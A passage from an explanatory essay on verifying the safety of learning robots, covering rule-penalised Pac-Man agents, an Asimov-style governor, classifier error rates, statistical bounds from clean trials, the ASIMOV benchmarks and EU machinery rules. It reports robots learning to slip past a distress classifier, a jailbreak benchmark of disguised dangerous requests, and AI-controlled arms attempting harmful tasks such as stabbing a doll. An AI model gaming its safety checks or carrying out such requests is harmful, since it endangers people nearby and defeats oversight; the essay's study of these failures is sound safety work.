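| Game reward and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game reward and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

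Training with penalties reduced violations, but the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Blocking forbidden moves without this training eliminated violations but ruined the agent's play, because it had learned to rely on those moves. Neufeld compares this agent to a car that detects that a road is private only at the gate and has to turn back. An agent that has also trained with the penalties plans a permitted route from the start.

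The combined agent still ate one ghost, which collided with Pac-Man just as Pac-Man swallowed the power pellet. The ghost was not edible before that move, so the move broke no rule on the list. This happened in a world of fifteen squares where the supervisor had perfect information.

Dennis and Fisher report a similar supervisor for a robot, a "governor" based on Asimov's laws. When a person seems to be walking towards danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could intercept them, a simulator predicts each outcome, and the governor chooses a suggestion by applying the first law, then the second, then the third. Researchers verified the governor with a model checker, using every possible combination of comparisons between two or three suggestions. Two suggestions can compare in three ways under each law (one is better, the other is better, or they tie), so a pair has 27 possible combinations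 across the three laws. The model checker confirmed, for example, that the governor chose a suggestion that violated the third law only if every alternative violated the first or second.

The proof is complete for the governor's choices but does not cover the simulator, which might wrongly predict that the person will stop in time. Dennis and Fisher also point out that the proof did not validate Asimov's laws against what the people concerned value.

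More recent supervisors work with robots that plan using large AI models. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer with three gates, which made such robots safer on a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. The planner and all three gates share one safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but a hazard that the policy leaves out could pass every gate.

### When a classifier supplies the facts

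Pac-Man's supervisor reads the ghost's position directly from the game. A care robot has to infer from a camera and a microphone whether the woman is distressed, probably with a learned classifier. The theorem prover then uses the classifier's label as a premise.

Suppose the rule is "if the resident is distressed, stop", and the classifier detects distress 95% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of calm residents. Residents are distressed at 1% of the home's 1,000 daily handovers.

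| | Labelled distressed | Labelled calm |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed (10 a day) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Calm (990 a day) | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The supervisor stops the robot 59 times a day, and about 50 of those stops are unnecessary. About once every two days, it lets the robot continue towards a distressed person. Each time, the theorem prover has a valid proof that the robot is following the rule, but the proof relies on a false premise.

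The designer can lower the classifier's threshold to miss fewer people in distress, but the robot will then make more unnecessary stops. The supervisor could also act on a probability instead of a label, stopping the robot whenever the estimated chance of distress exceeds, say, 2%. A proof can then establish that the robot stops whenever the estimate exceeds 2%.

The 95% figure is less reliable for two further reasons. It measures agreement with the labels people gave to a set of test recordings, and borderline cases may have no correct label. It may also not hold once the robot trains, because a robot that loses time at every stop may learn to approach people in ways the classifier handles badly, like the robot that used the bedroom's back door.

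### What 3,000 clean trials show

If nobody can write an adequate model, engineers can test the robot itself. Suppose that it completes 3,000 handovers without a single violation. If its true violation rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of such a result is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

If the robot breaks the rule in a fraction $p$ of handovers, the probability that 3,000 independent trials are all clean, meaning free of violations, is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so after 3,000 clean trials the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the robot breaks the rule in at most 0.1% of handovers. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same bound. In a home with 1,000 handovers a day, a rate of 0.1% is one violation a day. To lower the bound to one violation a year, the engineers would need about 1.1 million clean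 trials, which would take the same home three years.

The calculation assumes that the testers notice every violation. If they notice only 60% of frights, because some people hide them, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. If they notice only 20%, it rises to 0.5%. The engineers can estimate the detection rate by staging violations and counting how many the testers catch. However, an actor's pretended fright may be easier to notice than that of a frail woman who goes quiet.

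Independence between trials is an even stronger assumption. Suppose that the 3,000 trials consisted of 100 handovers to each of 30 residents, and that the robot either always frightens a given person or never does. The engineers then have only 30 independent observations. They can say with 95% confidence only that the robot would frighten fewer than about 9.5% of people like these residents.

A change of setting can weaken the result just as much. Suppose residents were drowsy in 60 of the 3,000 trials. Based on those 60 trials alone, the violation rate with drowsy people could be as high as 4.9%. This hardly affects the overall bound while only 2% of handovers involve drowsy people. But if the robot moves to a ward where half of handovers do, the overall rate could be 2.4%, or 24 violations a day, and still be consistent with the test results.

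### Semantic safety benchmarks and robot constitutions

Another way to test a robot is to compare its judgement with people's. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of questions from Google DeepMind about what robots should do. The paper uses "semantic safety" to mean common-sense constraints that depend on what things are, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

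Some of the questions came from hospital reports of injuries, and others started from photographs of ordinary rooms. For each photograph, an AI model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it. The first model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the new scene, and rules that would forbid the undesirable ones. Sermanet and colleagues assembled such rules into "constitutions", lists of principles in plain English that an AI model reads before it decides what the robot should do. Another program improved the lists by adding exceptions and nuance, which raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%.

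Later versions test more than judgements about a scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which also tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body and whether it can identify, from a video of an accident, the last moment at which someone could have prevented it. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an AI agent in charge of a robot refuses tasks that violate its constraints, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close, avoids tasks the robot cannot do, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous.

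The newest member of the family, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released on November 10, 2026, contains disguised requests for dangerous actions. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the model that supervises Google's latest robots, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for its predecessor. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays an article in Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement.

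Agreement with human labels shows that a model usually gives the answer most labelers preferred. The first ASIMOV benchmark has nearly three million instructions, but only 1,140 have human labels. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective and varies between individuals, and they settled the labels by vote. A model that matches the vote on a borderline case has predicted what the majority prefers, which may differ from what the woman in the armchair prefers.

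Leaving out disputed cases raises the score. In a companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested models on dilemmas from science fiction and used only answers on which the human judges had reached consensus. Agreement rose from 79.4% without a constitution to 95.8% with one, on 264 answers. They state that their constitutions are for research, not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

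A model's answers to questions may also be a poor guide to what it does with a robot. In September 2026, the company Robocurve let AI models control a pair of real robot arms and asked them to do five dangerous things, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll and none of the other 80. GPT-6 Astra refused two of 100 requests and completed 60. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that each request had a single fixed wording, so the rates may not carry over to other phrasings. Fable's 20% refusal rate is an average of 100% on one task and 0% on the other four, so it could have been very different if Robocurve had chosen other tasks.

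Response time is another gap. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks measure how quickly a system responds to danger in simulations and videos, but not from start to finish on a real robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that safety scores from simulation do not necessarily transfer to real robots.

### The case for narrow proofs

A proof about a narrow, measurable condition can still be valuable, especially if it holds whatever the learned policy does.

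Suppose that a simple limiter sits between the policy and the motors. It measures the distance to the nearest part of the woman's body and brakes when the distance becomes too short. The arm moves at no more than $v = 0.5$ m/s, the limiter reacts within $t = 0.1$ seconds, and the brakes slow the arm by at least $a = 1$ m/s every second. The arm then stops within

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 \text{ metres}$$

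Stopping takes 0.6 seconds. If her hand moves towards the arm at up to 0.5 m/s, it covers another 0.3 metres in that time. Allowing for a sensor error of up to 0.05 metres, the limiter has to brake at 0.525 metres to ensure that the arm stops before they touch. An engineer can prove this without examining the neural network, and the result holds even if the policy is badly trained, exploits its reward or has just been retrained. For the last part of a handover, the limiter could switch to a much lower speed and a limit on contact force.

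The proof also depends on explicit assumptions that the robot can monitor. It can measure its deceleration at every stop and slow down if the brakes wear, and it can record how fast people's hands move. The assumptions of the Markov chain for the handover can be monitored too. One is that the robot pauses on 9.9% of occasions when it is near the woman. If pauses rise to 30% on a new ward and the other risks stay the same, the probability of pressing too hard rises from 0.22% to 0.57%, above the limit. Staff can discover the rise in pauses and withdraw the robot before anyone gets hurt, which would not be possible with a test that waited for violations.

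Monitoring can only check assumptions that somebody has stated, so it will not reveal an unmodelled factor. But hard contact and scalding are important parts of "do not hurt her", and a proof that rules out most of the ways they can happen leaves fewer cases for human judgement.

### What law and standards require of a robot that learns

A robot that keeps learning after it goes on sale is harder to verify, because a test result applies only to the policy that the engineers tested. If the robot updates itself every week, its makers need another 3,000 clean handovers every week to keep the same bound.

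Current standards for industrial robots focus on how a robot is used. As the newsletter essay *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* explains, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 dropped the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than the machine. On that principle, an arm that is acceptable for handing over towels would need a new assessment before it served hot tea. Similarly, *ARC* (2026) notes that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests an AI model's behaviour but does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

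The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023 with a start date of January 2027, requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and an independent body must assess such software if it relies on self-evolving machine learning.

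These requirements suit the limiter, because a manufacturer can fix and verify the limits and let the policy learn inside them. The regulation does not require proof that the learned behaviour is considerate. It does require manufacturers to address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause people, but it gives no measure of stress, so whoever assesses the care robot will have to decide what counts as frightening.

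Some developers avoid the question of verification by excluding safety-critical work. In its model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind says its robotics models should not be used for such work, including in healthcare.
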